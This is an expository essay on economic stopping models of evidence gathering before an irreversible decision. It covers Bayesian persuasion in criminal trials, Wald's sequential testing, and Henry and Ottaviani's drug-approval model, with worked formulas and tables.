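# Gathering Evidence Until an Irreversible Decision: Stopping Models of Drug Approval and Criminal Trials

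## What these models describe

In stopping models of evidence gathering, one party collects evidence over time, at a cost, and chooses when to stop for good. Another party then makes a single irreversible decision, and both receive their payoffs. Economists use these models to study how regulators approve drugs and how criminal cases reach a verdict. The models combine two older lines of work. The first is the statistician Abraham Wald's analysis, from the 1940s, of when a researcher should stop sampling and decide. The second is the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which concerns how far someone who controls the evidence can sway a decision maker who reasons correctly from it.

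Drug approval is the standard case. A pharmaceutical company has a new drug, and nobody knows yet whether it works. The company pays for clinical trials, and the regulator sees the results as they come in. After a run of good results, the company files for approval, and the regulator approves or refuses. The company may instead drop the drug if it gets a run of bad results. It profits from an approved drug whether or not the drug works, while patients gain only if it does. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) built their model in *Research and the Approval Process* around this conflict, and they note that it also fits a developer who tests a new technology to attract a buyer, or a division of a firm that wants headquarters to launch its product.

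A criminal investigation is similar. Police officers, forensic experts and lawyers gather evidence about a defendant, which costs money until the investigation ends and the court convicts or acquits. In *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, Siegel and Strulovici (2019) model an investigation with a cost that accrues until the verdict and a probability of guilt that rises and falls with the evidence.

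The two models share a structure, as Escudé and Sinander (2022) point out in *Slow Persuasion*. The state of the world is either good or bad, stays fixed throughout, and is observed by nobody. An *informer* gathers evidence about it, slowly and in public, and bears the cost. Once the informer stops, it cannot resume. An *evaluator* then makes a final decision to approve or reject, and payoffs follow. (Other papers call the informer the sender or principal, and the evaluator the receiver, agent or decision maker.) In a trial, the good state is "guilty" and approval is "conviction".

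Small changes to this form give quite different models. In Escudé and Sinander's own model, the decision maker acts at every moment, and the sender gets a payoff from each action. In several other models, the evaluator ends the game by acting, even if the informer wants to continue.

### Beliefs, cutoffs and errors

Before any evidence arrives, the informer and the evaluator share a *prior*, the probability they both give to the good state. The *belief*, written q, is that probability after they have taken account of everything seen so far. They update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior is 30%, and a small trial succeeds 80% of the time with a drug that works and 20% of the time with one that does not. A success then raises the belief to

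0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

and a failure lowers it to about 0.10. The chance of a success is 0.38 and the chance of a failure 0.62, so the average of the two possible beliefs is 0.30 again. The same is true of any experiment: nobody can expect in advance to end up more convinced. An informer can choose how widely the belief spreads out, but has no way to shift its average. (In the stopping models evidence comes in such fine grains that the belief moves continuously instead of jumping.)

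The evaluator has to turn a belief into a decision. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, rejection pays the evaluator zero, and approval pays a positive amount v_G in the good state and a negative amount v_B in the bad one. The *myopic cutoff* q̂ is the belief at which an evaluator who must decide now is indifferent between the two:

q̂ v_G + (1 − q̂) v_B = 0, so q̂ = −v_B / (v_G − v_B).

If a working drug gives patients a benefit of 2 and a bad drug causes them a loss of 3, the cutoff is 3/5, or 60%. This cutoff is myopic because it leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence.

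The same arithmetic applies to criminal trials. In one of Siegel and Strulovici's examples, convicting a guilty defendant instead of letting him go raises social welfare by 8/9, and convicting an innocent one lowers it by 4/9. The cutoff is therefore 1/3, so this court would convict some people who are probably innocent. The example uses convenient numbers and is no guide to where a real court should set its cutoff. An earlier draft, *On the Design of Criminal Trials* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2015), uses a more familiar-looking cutoff of 0.9, under which a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty goes free. By the formula above, that cutoff means that a wrongful conviction does nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good.

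Decisions made on incomplete evidence can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* (type I error) is approval in the bad state, as when a useless drug reaches the market or an innocent person goes to prison. A *false negative* (type II error) is rejection in the good state. How common these errors are depends on the belief at which research stops. If every approval comes at a belief of exactly 60% (the *approval standard*, S), then on average 40 of every 100 approved drugs do not work. If the company gives up whenever the belief falls to 10% (the *rejection standard*, s), then on average 10 of every 100 abandoned drugs would have worked.

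### The prosecutor and the judge

The usual starting point for thinking about persuasion is a model that does not include time, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In it, a prosecutor faces a judge, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model has her convict.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

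The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask the expert witness. He can choose any investigation for free, but he must report the outcome in full. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation reveals the truth.

He can do twice as well. His best investigation always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant. For an innocent one, it returns "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7. The three investigations compare as follows for 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty.

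| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

When the judge sees "guilty", she knows that half the defendants with this result are innocent, and a 50% chance of guilt is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and understands the prosecutor's strategy. Each verdict is the best she can give on the evidence she has. The problem is how the prosecutor chose to gather that evidence.

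No investigation can lead to conviction in more than 60% of cases. The judge convicts only if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and her beliefs must average 0.3 across cases, so the share of convictions times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3. If a "guilty" result made the judge strictly prefer to convict, the prosecutor could have the investigation return "guilty" for a few more innocent people, and she would still convict. If some guilty people received an "innocent" result, he could have the investigation return "guilty" for them instead and win more convictions. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge is therefore exactly indifferent when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits.

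The last column of the table shows that the judge gets 70 verdicts right with or without the prosecutor's investigation, so the evidence does not increase the number she gets right.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the 50% cutoff, which comes from treating the two errors as equally bad. Robertson objects that wrongful convictions are the worse error in reality, and studies a judge who is averse to losses. He finds that the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion even when this aversion is extreme, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate it. The benefit can become small, though. With a cutoff of 90%, the prosecutor's best investigation would lead to convictions for 0.3/0.9, or one third, of defendants, against 30% under full disclosure. About three innocent people in every 100 defendants would go to prison, compared with 30 under the 50% cutoff.

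The example also assumes that both sides know the prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%, the share of defendants who are guilty could be anywhere from 20% to about 70%. It is 20% if every convicted defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty and every acquitted defendant is certainly innocent. It is about 70% if every convicted defendant is certainly guilty and every acquitted defendant has just under a 50% chance of being guilty.

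The model assumes that the prosecutor chooses an investigation beforehand and cannot hide what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this with *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. The ruling supports the assumption about disclosure, but the model also assumes that prosecutors control what evidence comes to light. The ruling does not give them that control, and an unexpected witness could spoil their plan.

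### The concave envelope

You can read the 60% off a graph, and the same method works far beyond this example. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

An investigation splits the prior into possible beliefs whose probability-weighted average is the prior. When there are two possible beliefs, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between their points on the graph. For a fully revealing investigation, the line runs from belief 0, where the payoff is 0, to belief 1, where it is 1, so the expected payoff at a prior of 0.3 is 0.3. For the best investigation, the line runs from belief 0 to belief 0.5, where the payoff is already 1, so the expected payoff is 0.6.

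The *concave envelope* is the lowest concave function that lies on or above the payoff function. Here it is V(q) = 2q up to a belief of 0.5, and 1 beyond that. Its value at the prior is the highest expected payoff any investigation can yield. Persuasion helps only where the envelope lies above the payoff function. Here the two coincide for priors of 0.5 and above, since the judge convicts anyway. For a general cutoff q̂ and a prior q₀ below it, the best investigation succeeds with probability q₀/q̂.

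In the stopping models, the envelope is an upper bound on the informer's value. An informer who must pay for evidence, or who dislikes delay, falls below it. The informer also has far less choice than the prosecutor, since at each instant the only options are to continue or to stop. Even so, Henry and Ottaviani prove that when the informer may ask for approval only once, the informer's value rises to the envelope as the cost of research and the discount rate both go to zero. This informer doesn't have to commit to a plan in advance, because they have no reason to continue once the belief reaches the cutoff and, while research is free, no reason to give up before then.

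### Who the "prosecutor" is

The criminal trial models of Kamenica and Gentzkow and of Siegel and Strulovici differ in who collects the evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, it is a prosecutor who wants only convictions. Siegel and Strulovici explicitly set aside the biases of police, prosecutors and experts, and give the job to a social planner. The planner wants suitable punishment for the guilty and none for the innocent, and weighs this against the cost of further evidence.

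Escudé and Sinander group Siegel and Strulovici's model with Henry and Ottaviani's. The two models are alike in their timing, but nobody in Siegel and Strulovici's planner's problem is trying to persuade anyone. That problem is much closer to the one Wald's lone statistician faces, with a rule for verdicts added. A result about how long the planner would keep investigating therefore does not predict how long a district attorney would.

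### What a user of these models must choose

To apply the common form to a real institution, a modeller must specify who pays for the evidence, who decides when to stop gathering it, who takes the final action, what each party gains and who can make binding promises. The three main works specify these as follows.

| | Kamenica and Gentzkow | Henry and Ottaviani | Siegel and Strulovici |
|---|---|---|---|
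| Who pays | Nobody; evidence is free | The informer | The planner |
| Who stops | No stopping; the prosecutor picks one investigation | The informer, though the evaluator may be able to hold out for more | The planner |
| Who acts | The judge | The evaluator | A fixed rule that turns the final belief into a sentence |
| What the evidence gatherer gains | 1 for any conviction | A fixed benefit from approval in either state | Social welfare |
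| What the decision maker gains | 1 for a just verdict | A benefit in the good state, a loss in the bad one | No separate interest |
| Who can commit | The prosecutor, to the investigation and an honest report | Depends on the arrangement | The verdict rule is set in advance |

When one party pays for evidence and another decides, their interests can conflict even if neither is biased, because an evaluator who gets evidence for free will want more of it than the informer wants to fund. The assumption that the informer gets a fixed benefit from approval suits a company that profits whether or not the drug is good, but a company that expects lawsuits or a ruined reputation would lose something if the drug is bad. Henry and Ottaviani say that their model can handle such losses, though with more cases to work through.

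Henry and Ottaviani assume that the evidence is public. They would get the same outcomes if the informer saw the results privately and could prove them to the evaluator, as long as the evaluator could observe how long the research had lasted. If the evaluator couldn't observe this, a company could run trials for three years and present only the best eighteen months.

Henry and Ottaviani's three arrangements differ in who, if anyone, can commit. Under *informer authority*, the company may apply for approval only once, and the evaluator must then accept or reject. Under *no commitment*, neither side can bind itself, so the evaluator can refuse for now and wait for more evidence. Under *evaluator commitment*, the evaluator sets the approval standard before research starts.

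## Turning evidence into beliefs and solving the one-person problem

Evidence arrives in the same way under all three arrangements. Henry and Ottaviani represent the results so far as a running score, x. In a drug trial, you can think of it as a tally that goes up when a patient does better than expected and down when a patient does worse. If the drug is good, the score rises at an average rate of μ per unit of time. If the drug is bad, the score falls at the same average rate. Chance adds noise with a variance of ρ² per unit of time, so a bad drug can have a good year. (Mathematicians call this process a Brownian motion with drift.)

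The equal and opposite trends are a convention. If a useless drug had a trend of zero and a working one a trend of 2μ, you could subtract μ from both and get the same model.

### From the score to the belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to the *log-odds*, ℓ = ln(q/(1 − q)). They are 0 at a belief of 50%, about −0.85 at 30% and about 2.94 at 95%. On this scale, updating is addition. A given score x is more likely under one state than the other, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is 2μx/ρ². The log-odds after research are therefore

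ℓ = ℓ₀ + 2μx/ρ²,

where ℓ₀ stands for the log-odds of the prior.

Suppose μ = 1 and ρ² = 4 per year, and the prior is 30%. A score of 3 adds 2 × 1 × 3/4 = 1.5 to the log-odds, raising them from −0.85 to 0.65, which is a belief of about 66%. A score of −3 lowers the belief from 30% to about 9%. The path the score took doesn't matter, nor does whether it took six months or three years. Because the two trends are equal and opposite, the passage of time alone favours neither state.

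The log-odds are a multiple of the score, so they also have a trend and some noise. In the good state they rise at the average rate

μ′ = 2μ²/ρ²,

and in the bad state they fall at that rate. Their variance is 2μ′ per unit of time in both. The single number μ′ therefore measures how fast people learn. In the example it is 0.5 per year. A trial that enrols twice as many patients a year doubles both μ and ρ², and so doubles μ′. If it also costs twice as much to run, the research is no cheaper or dearer for what it teaches. This is why the results below depend on the cost of research only through the *cost ratio*, κ = c/μ′, where c is the cost per unit of time.

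Someone whose belief is above 50% expects the log-odds to rise, because they think the good state is more likely. That seems to contradict the point that nobody can expect to end up more convinced. The explanation is that the belief is a curved function of the log-odds. At a belief of q, the expected trend in the log-odds is (2q − 1)μ′, and the belief changes by q(1 − q) for each unit of change in the log-odds. Itô's lemma, the calculus rule for functions of a noisy process, adds a correction equal to half the variance times the second derivative. The expected change in the belief per unit of time is then

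q(1 − q)(2q − 1)μ′ + μ′q(1 − q)(1 − 2q) = 0.

The belief is thus a *martingale*, a process whose expected future value equals its current value. It changes only through noise, which has a variance of 2μ′q²(1 − q)² per unit of time. This variance is about 28 times larger at a belief of 50% than at 95%, so the same month of trials moves an undecided person much more than a confident one.

### The chance of approval and the error rates

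Suppose the company stops when the belief reaches either the rejection standard s or the approval standard S. It will reach one of them eventually. As Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2015), in *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion*, prove for a wider class of problems, with unlimited evidence the belief converges to 0 or 1, whichever is true. Let P be the chance of reaching S first. The final belief must average out to the prior q, so

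q = P × S + (1 − P) × s, which gives P = (q − s)/(S − s).

This formula doesn't include the cost of research or the speed of learning. A slower trial takes longer to reach either standard, but the odds of reaching one before the other stay the same.

With a prior of 30%, an abandonment standard of 10% and an approval standard of 60%, the chance of approval is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Out of 100 such drugs, the evaluator approves 40, of which 16 are bad, and the company abandons 60, of which 6 are good. These numbers change as follows when the company becomes more or less stubborn and the approval standard stays at 60%.

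| Rejection standard | Approved, per 100 drugs | Bad drugs approved | Good drugs abandoned | Chance that a bad drug wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never gives up) | 50 | 20 | 0 | 29% |
| 10% | 40 | 16 | 6 | 23% |
| 20% | 25 | 10 | 15 | 14% |

In every row, 40% of the approved drugs are bad, as a standard of 60% implies. The last column is the share of all bad drugs that get through. This is the type I error rate, and it depends on both standards and on the prior:

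type I error rate = (1 − S)(q − s) / ((1 − q)(S − s)),

type II error rate = s(S − q) / (q(S − s)).

Raising the approval standard reduces type I errors but increases type II errors. If S goes from 60% to 80% while s stays at 10%, the type I error rate falls from 23% to about 8%, and the type II error rate rises from 20% to about 24%. More drugs, including some good ones, fall to the rejection standard before they can reach the higher approval standard.

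### Stopping while you are ahead

In ordinary significance testing, a company that stops collecting data as soon as the results look good enough would be cheating. Someone who runs a 5% test after every new batch of data, and never gives up, will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

The evaluator in these models has nothing to correct for. The company's decision to stop depends only on results that both sides have seen. Whatever path the score has taken, the company is just as likely to stop there if the drug is good as if it is bad, so the decision cancels out of Bayes' rule. (This would change if the company had private information. Stopping early might then reveal something that the score did not.)

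Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, used simulations to check whether the final odds stay accurate when the data determine when an experiment stops. He generated data either from a null hypothesis of no effect or from an alternative with an effect size of 0.4, with even prior odds. He first ran 20,000 experiments of 10 observations under each hypothesis and picked out those whose final odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the null. The null had produced 3,072 of them and the alternative 858, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, close to the calculated odds. He then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. The final odds now clumped at the stopping points, but they were still accurate. They also stayed accurate when he stopped on a significant p-value, although this raised the type I error rate of the significance test from its nominal 5% to 11.5%.

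The medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against them. In a discussion with the Bayesian L. J. Savage and others, published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, he said that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

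The table above is consistent with both views. In every row, an evaluator who sees a belief of 60% can take it at face value. Someone who cares about how many bad drugs reach the market also needs to know the company's rejection standard, because a company that is slower to give up gets more bad drugs approved.

There is a limit to what stubbornness can achieve, though. For a company that never gives up, s is 0 and the type I error rate becomes

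(q/(1 − q)) × ((1 − S)/S).

With a prior of 30% and an approval standard of 95%, this is about 2.3%, however long the company keeps trying. With an approval standard of 50%, it is 3/7, which is also the share of innocent defendants who get a "guilty" result from the prosecutor's best investigation.

The claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping has had at least three meanings, according to *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018). It can mean that the conclusion from given data does not depend on the stopping rule, that the posterior odds stay accurate (which Rouder tested), or that the kind of error rates Armitage cared about stay under control. The paper proves versions of all three, but concludes that performance in practice depends crucially on the models, the priors and the purpose of the analysis. A companion paper, *Why optional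 stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018), varies Rouder's experiment and finds problems when researchers use default or pragmatic priors, which it says they do in most practical applications.

The stopping models avoid this problem by assuming that the shared prior is correct and that there are only two possible states. A real regulator has to estimate the 30% prior, and if the estimate is wrong, then among the drugs it gives a 60% chance of working, the share that work won't be 60%.

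### Wald's problem

Someone has to choose the two standards. In the simplest case, one person pays for the research, decides when to stop and makes the final decision, so there are no conflicting interests.

This problem arose during the Second World War, when the military wanted more efficient ways to test anti-aircraft gunnery. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis were given a version of it, and QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how it led to Wald's work. Wald published his theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) and extended it in his book *Sequential Analysis* (1947). His test tracks the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit. He credited the basic idea of a sequential test to a 1929 paper by Dodge and Romig.

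Economists took up the problem quickly. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a decision maker who, at each stage, either takes one of several actions or pays for more information. The continuous-time version that Henry and Ottaviani use goes back to work in the 1950s and 1960s by the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev and others.

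To solve it, start with the person's value, V(q), which is what they expect to gain from here on if they act optimally. While research continues, they pay c per unit of time. In return the belief moves around, which is useful because they can respond to where it goes. On average the belief stays where it is, so any expected gain has to come from the curvature of V. It equals half the variance of the belief times the second derivative:

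μ′q²(1 − q)² V″(q) = c, or V″(q) = κ/(q²(1 − q)²).

The function L(q) = (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)) has exactly 1/(q²(1 − q)²) as its second derivative. While research continues, the value is therefore

V(q) = κL(q) + a + bq

for some constants a and b.

L is zero at a belief of 50% and grows without limit as the belief approaches 0 or 1. *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* (Morris and Strack, 2019) shows that the expected cost of research is proportional to the expected change in L between the start and the end of research. This result also links these models to ones without time. In the notation here, the expected cost is κ times that expected change, and the expected duration is the expected change divided by μ′.

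For the company that starts at 30% and stops at 10% or 60%, L is about 0.34 at the start and averages 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 1.76, or about 1.09, at the end. The difference is 0.75, so with μ′ = 0.5 per year the research lasts a year and a half on average. Reaching complete certainty would take infinite time and money, so anyone who pays for research stops short of it.

### Choosing the two standards

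That leaves four unknowns, a, b, s and S, so we need four equations. Two come from *value matching*, which requires the value of continuing to equal what the person gets by stopping, at the moment of stopping. The other two come from *smooth pasting*, which requires the slopes to be equal as well.

At the approval standard, the value of continuing must have the same slope as the payoff from approval, because otherwise the person could do better by approving earlier or later. If the value of continuing had a steeper slope, then just below the standard continuing would be worth less than approving, so the person should have approved earlier. If it had a flatter slope, the value would have a downward-pointing kink at the standard, and it would pay to wait a little longer. Over a short time h, the belief moves up or down by an amount on the order of √h, and the kink turns this movement into an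 expected gain of the same order. The cost of waiting is only proportional to h, so the gain exceeds the cost when the wait is short enough. For example, when h is 0.0001, √h is 0.01, which is a hundred times as large.

The argument assumes that the person can move the stopping point. If a regulator sets the approval standard, a company's value must still equal its payoff at that standard, but their slopes will generally differ.

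The solution can also be seen on a graph of the payoff from stopping immediately minus κL(q). The concave envelope of this curve has a straight stretch that touches the curve at two points, and these are the two standards. Between them, V is κL(q) plus the straight line. When research is free, κ is zero and this is the envelope from the prosecutor's problem. *A Bayesian sequential soft classification problem for a Brownian motion's drift* (Campbell and Zhang, 2025) uses the same picture upside down because its decision maker minimises losses, so the solution is the line that touches a curve at two points from below.

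They also show that whether any research is worthwhile can depend on the final decision being a choice between two actions. In their model, the decision maker reports a probability and incurs a penalty that varies smoothly with the size of the error. If the evidence is weak enough relative to its cost, no research is worthwhile at any belief. In the approval problem, the payoff has a kink at the myopic cutoff, where the best decision switches from rejection to approval. Some research is therefore worthwhile for beliefs close enough to the cutoff, however expensive it is, although the range of such beliefs may be tiny.

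Henry and Ottaviani derive the same two standards differently. They find the best rejection standard for each possible approval standard, and the best approval standard for each rejection standard, then look for the pair where both are optimal. They show in their online appendix that neither choice depends on the current belief, so someone who draws up the plan when the belief is 30% will still want to follow it when the belief reaches 50% or 15%.

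Constant standards depend on the two-state setup. If the drug could have any of a range of effects, a day's evidence would move the belief less and less over time, as Ekström and Vaicenavicius show. The standards would then change as the research went on, and there is generally no explicit formula for them. A more recent extension, Adusumilli's *How to sample and when to stop sampling*, drops the prior. The experimenter also chooses which of two treatments to give next, and the goal is to find the policy that limits regret in the worst case.

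### A running example

Several later sections use the following example. The prior is 30% and nobody discounts the future. The informer gains 1 from approval whether the drug is good or bad. The evaluator gains 4 from approving a good drug and loses 4 from approving a bad one, so the evaluator's myopic cutoff is 50%. Rejection gives everyone zero.

Henry and Ottaviani's benchmark is a planner who adds up the two parties' payoffs and pays for the research. Approval is worth 4 + 1 = 5 to the planner in the good state and −4 + 1 = −3 in the bad one. If the planner believes the state is good with probability q, the expected value of approval is 5q − 3(1 − q) = 8q − 3, so the planner's myopic cutoff is 3/8, or 37.5%. This is lower than the evaluator's cutoff because the planner also counts the company's profit. If the planner had to decide at the prior, it would reject, since approval would be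 worth −0.6. If the truth were available for free, the planner would approve only in the good state, which has a 30% probability, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

In this example, value matching and smooth pasting require

- at s: κL(s) + a + bs = 0 and κL′(s) + b = 0;
- at S: κL(S) + a + bS = 8S − 3 and κL′(S) + b = 8.

The slope of L is L′(q) = 2 ln(q/(1 − q)) + (2q − 1)/(q(1 − q)). Subtracting one slope condition from the other gives L′(S) − L′(s) = 8/κ.

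For κ = 0.5, the solution is s ≈ 0.121 and S ≈ 0.753. As a check, L′ is about 4.94 at the approval standard and −11.06 at the rejection standard, and these slopes differ by 16, as they should. The value while research continues is then roughly 0.5L(q) + 5.53q − 1.42, which is about 0.41 at the prior.

The same method gives the planner's solution for other cost ratios.

| | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
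|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection standard | 0.121 | 0.204 | 0.276 |
| Approval standard | 0.753 | 0.599 | 0.490 |
| Approved, per 100 drugs | 28.3 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| Bad drugs approved | 7.0 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| Good drugs abandoned | 8.7 | 15.4 | 24.5 |
| Expected research cost per drug | 0.447 | 0.291 | 0.089 |
| Planner's value per drug | 0.407 | 0.145 | 0.014 |

As research gets more expensive, the two standards move towards the planner's cutoff of 37.5%, and the planner requires less evidence to approve or abandon a drug. The number of good drugs abandoned rises steadily. The number of bad drugs approved first rises and then falls, because at κ = 2 the planner abandons nearly nine drugs in ten. Those it approves are slightly more likely to be bad than good, and an evaluator considering only its own payoff would reject them.

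When κ exceeds about 2.7, the rejection standard is above the prior and the planner rejects the drug without doing any research. To illustrate the units, suppose approval is worth $1 billion to the company. At κ = 0.5, a trial long enough to shift the log-odds by 1 on average would cost $500 million. If the drug is good and the results are typical, that trial would raise the belief from 30% to about 54%.

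### What discounting changes

So far a dollar next year has been worth as much as a dollar today. With a discount rate of r, waiting has a second cost on top of c, because it postpones the benefits of approval. While research continues, the value now satisfies

μ′q²(1 − q)² V″(q) = c + rV(q),

and κL(q) plus a straight line no longer solves it.

The chance of reaching each standard also has to give way to a discounted chance, in which an approval after a time T counts only as e^(−rT) of an immediate one. Henry and Ottaviani give formulas for these. First define

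R₁ = ½(1 − √(1 + 4r/μ′)) and R₂ = ½(1 + √(1 + 4r/μ′)).

Let H be the distance between the two standards in log-odds, and h the distance from the rejection standard up to the current belief. If the drug is good, the discounted chances of approval and rejection are

A_G = (e^(−R₁h) − e^(−R₂h)) / (e^(−R₁H) − e^(−R₂H)),

Z_G = (e^(R₂(H−h)) − e^(R₁(H−h))) / (e^(R₂H) − e^(R₁H)).

The formulas for a bad drug are similar, and averaging over the two states leaves something simple:

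A = (q/S) A_G and Z = (q/s) Z_G.

When r shrinks to zero, A becomes (q − s)/(S − s) again. The planner's expected payoff in the running example is

A(8S − 3) − (c/r)(1 − A − Z).

The second term is the cost of research. Paying c forever would cost c/r in today's money, but the planner avoids the payments that would come after research ends.

With κ = 0.5 again and time measured so that μ′ = 1, setting r = 0.1 raises the planner's rejection standard from 0.121 to 0.129 and lowers the approval standard from 0.753 to about 0.698. The value drops from 0.407 to about 0.356. The approval standard changes much more because further trials delay a sizeable benefit when the planner is about to approve, but almost none when the planner is about to give up.

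Discounting matters most for an evaluator who gets research for free. Delay is then the only drawback of asking for more evidence, and without discounting, the evaluator would never have a reason to stop.

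## Solving the informer's problem

The planner in Wald's problem chooses both standards. Under informer authority, the company pays for the research and decides when it ends, and the evaluator can only accept or reject a single application. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to American medicine after 1905, when a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs on the evidence suppliers presented. The council could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't ask for more research.

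### The moves at each instant

At each instant the informer can research a little longer, apply for approval, or abandon the drug. If it researches, both sides see the result and the informer faces the same three options an instant later. If it applies, the evaluator approves or rejects, and the game ends either way. Henry and Ottaviani look for an equilibrium in which each party's choice depends only on the current belief and is the best one available at every belief. (Game theorists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium.)

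The evaluator moves last. In the running example, approval at a belief of q is worth 4q − 4(1 − q) = 8q − 4 to the evaluator, which is positive when q is above 50%. The evaluator would like the company to believe a threat to reject any application below 80%, because the company would then have to gather more evidence. But if an application arrives at 60%, approval is worth 0.8 and rejection is worth nothing. Rejecting it can't influence anything later, because the game is about to end. The company knows that the evaluator will therefore approve, so it ignores the threat.

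The evaluator therefore approves at any belief above 50%. At exactly 50% it is indifferent, but in equilibrium it has to approve, because otherwise the company would want to apply at the lowest belief above 50%, and no such belief exists.

This makes the approval standard equal to the evaluator's myopic cutoff. Once the belief reaches the cutoff, the company is sure of approval and applies immediately, because more research would cost money and might bring bad news. If it applied earlier, the evaluator would permanently reject the drug.

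The company also has no reason to research at 20% if it plans to quit when the belief climbs to 35%, because it would be paying for evidence that could never lead to approval. The beliefs at which it researches therefore form one unbroken range that ends at the cutoff, and the only unknown is where the range begins.

### Why the informer pays for evidence

The company earns the same from approval whether or not the drug works, so it pays for evidence only because its payoff jumps at the cutoff, not because it values the truth for its own sake. At a belief of 30%, an application would fail. If the evidence lowers the belief to 10%, it would still fail, and the company has lost only what it spent on research. If the evidence raises the belief to 50%, the company gains 1 from approval.

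Above the cutoff this reverses, because evidence could only take away an approval the company already has. The company would prefer to do no research and get every drug approved immediately.

### Deriving the rejection standard

Let v be the informer's gain from approval, and take any fixed approval standard S. (Under informer authority S is the myopic cutoff, but the same solution is useful when the evaluator can set a higher one.) As in Wald's problem without discounting, the informer's value during research is κL(q) + a + bq. It has to satisfy three conditions:

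- at s, the value is zero: κL(s) + a + bs = 0;
- at s, the slope is zero: κL′(s) + b = 0;
- at S, the value is v: κL(S) + a + bS = v.

The slope condition applies only at s, because s is the only standard that the informer chooses. The second condition gives b = −κL′(s), and the first then gives a. Substituting both into the third leaves one equation:

v/κ = L(S) − L(s) − L′(s)(S − s).

The graph of L is a bowl-shaped curve. If you draw the tangent to the curve at s and extend it to S, the right-hand side of the equation is the height of the curve above that line at S. Moving s to the left increases this gap. The informer's best s makes the gap equal to v/κ, so a more valuable approval or cheaper research lowers s and makes the informer more persistent.

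When S is 1/2, as in the running example, the logarithms cancel. Writing R for v/κ, the equation becomes

R = (1 − 2s)² / (2s(1 − s)), so s = ½(1 − √(R/(R + 2))).

With v = 1 and κ = 0.5, R is 2 and the rejection standard is about 0.146. For a prior of 30%, the chance of approval is (0.3 − 0.146)/(0.5 − 0.146), or about 43%. The results for other cost ratios follow.

| | κ near 0 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
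|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection standard | 0 | 0.044 | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.276 |
| Approved, per 100 drugs | 60 | 56.2 | 43.4 | 30.7 | 10.6 |
| Bad drugs approved | 30 | 28.1 | 21.7 | 15.4 | 5.3 |
| Good drugs abandoned | 0 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 14.6 | 24.7 |
| Expected research cost per drug | 0 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| Informer's value per drug | 0.600 | 0.472 | 0.251 | 0.119 | 0.013 |

In every column, half of the approved drugs are bad, because the standard is 50%. The evaluator's expected payoff is therefore always zero, the same as if it refused every drug. Research costs change how many drugs are approved, but not the evaluator's expected payoff.

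Total spending on research is highest for intermediate cost ratios. When research is very expensive, the company gives up after a little bad news and spends less overall. Once κ exceeds about 2.6, the rejection standard is above the prior and the company never starts research.

### Why a tougher standard makes the informer give up sooner

Now suppose that approval requires a higher belief. This moves S to the right on the graph of L, which widens the gap between the curve and the line. To bring the gap back to v/κ, the informer has to move s to the right too. Henry and Ottaviani prove (Proposition 1) that the best rejection standard also rises with S when there is discounting.

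The economic reason is that the prize is the same but the company now has further to go. An informer who was only just willing to continue at 14.6% faces a longer and less promising programme of trials, and it would rather stop. With κ = 0.5 and a prior of 30%, the informer responds to different standards like this:

| Approval standard | Best rejection standard | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
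| 50% | 14.6% | 43% |
| 60% | 19.1% | 27% |
| 75% | 28.4% | 3% |
| 90% | 46.4% | none; research never starts |

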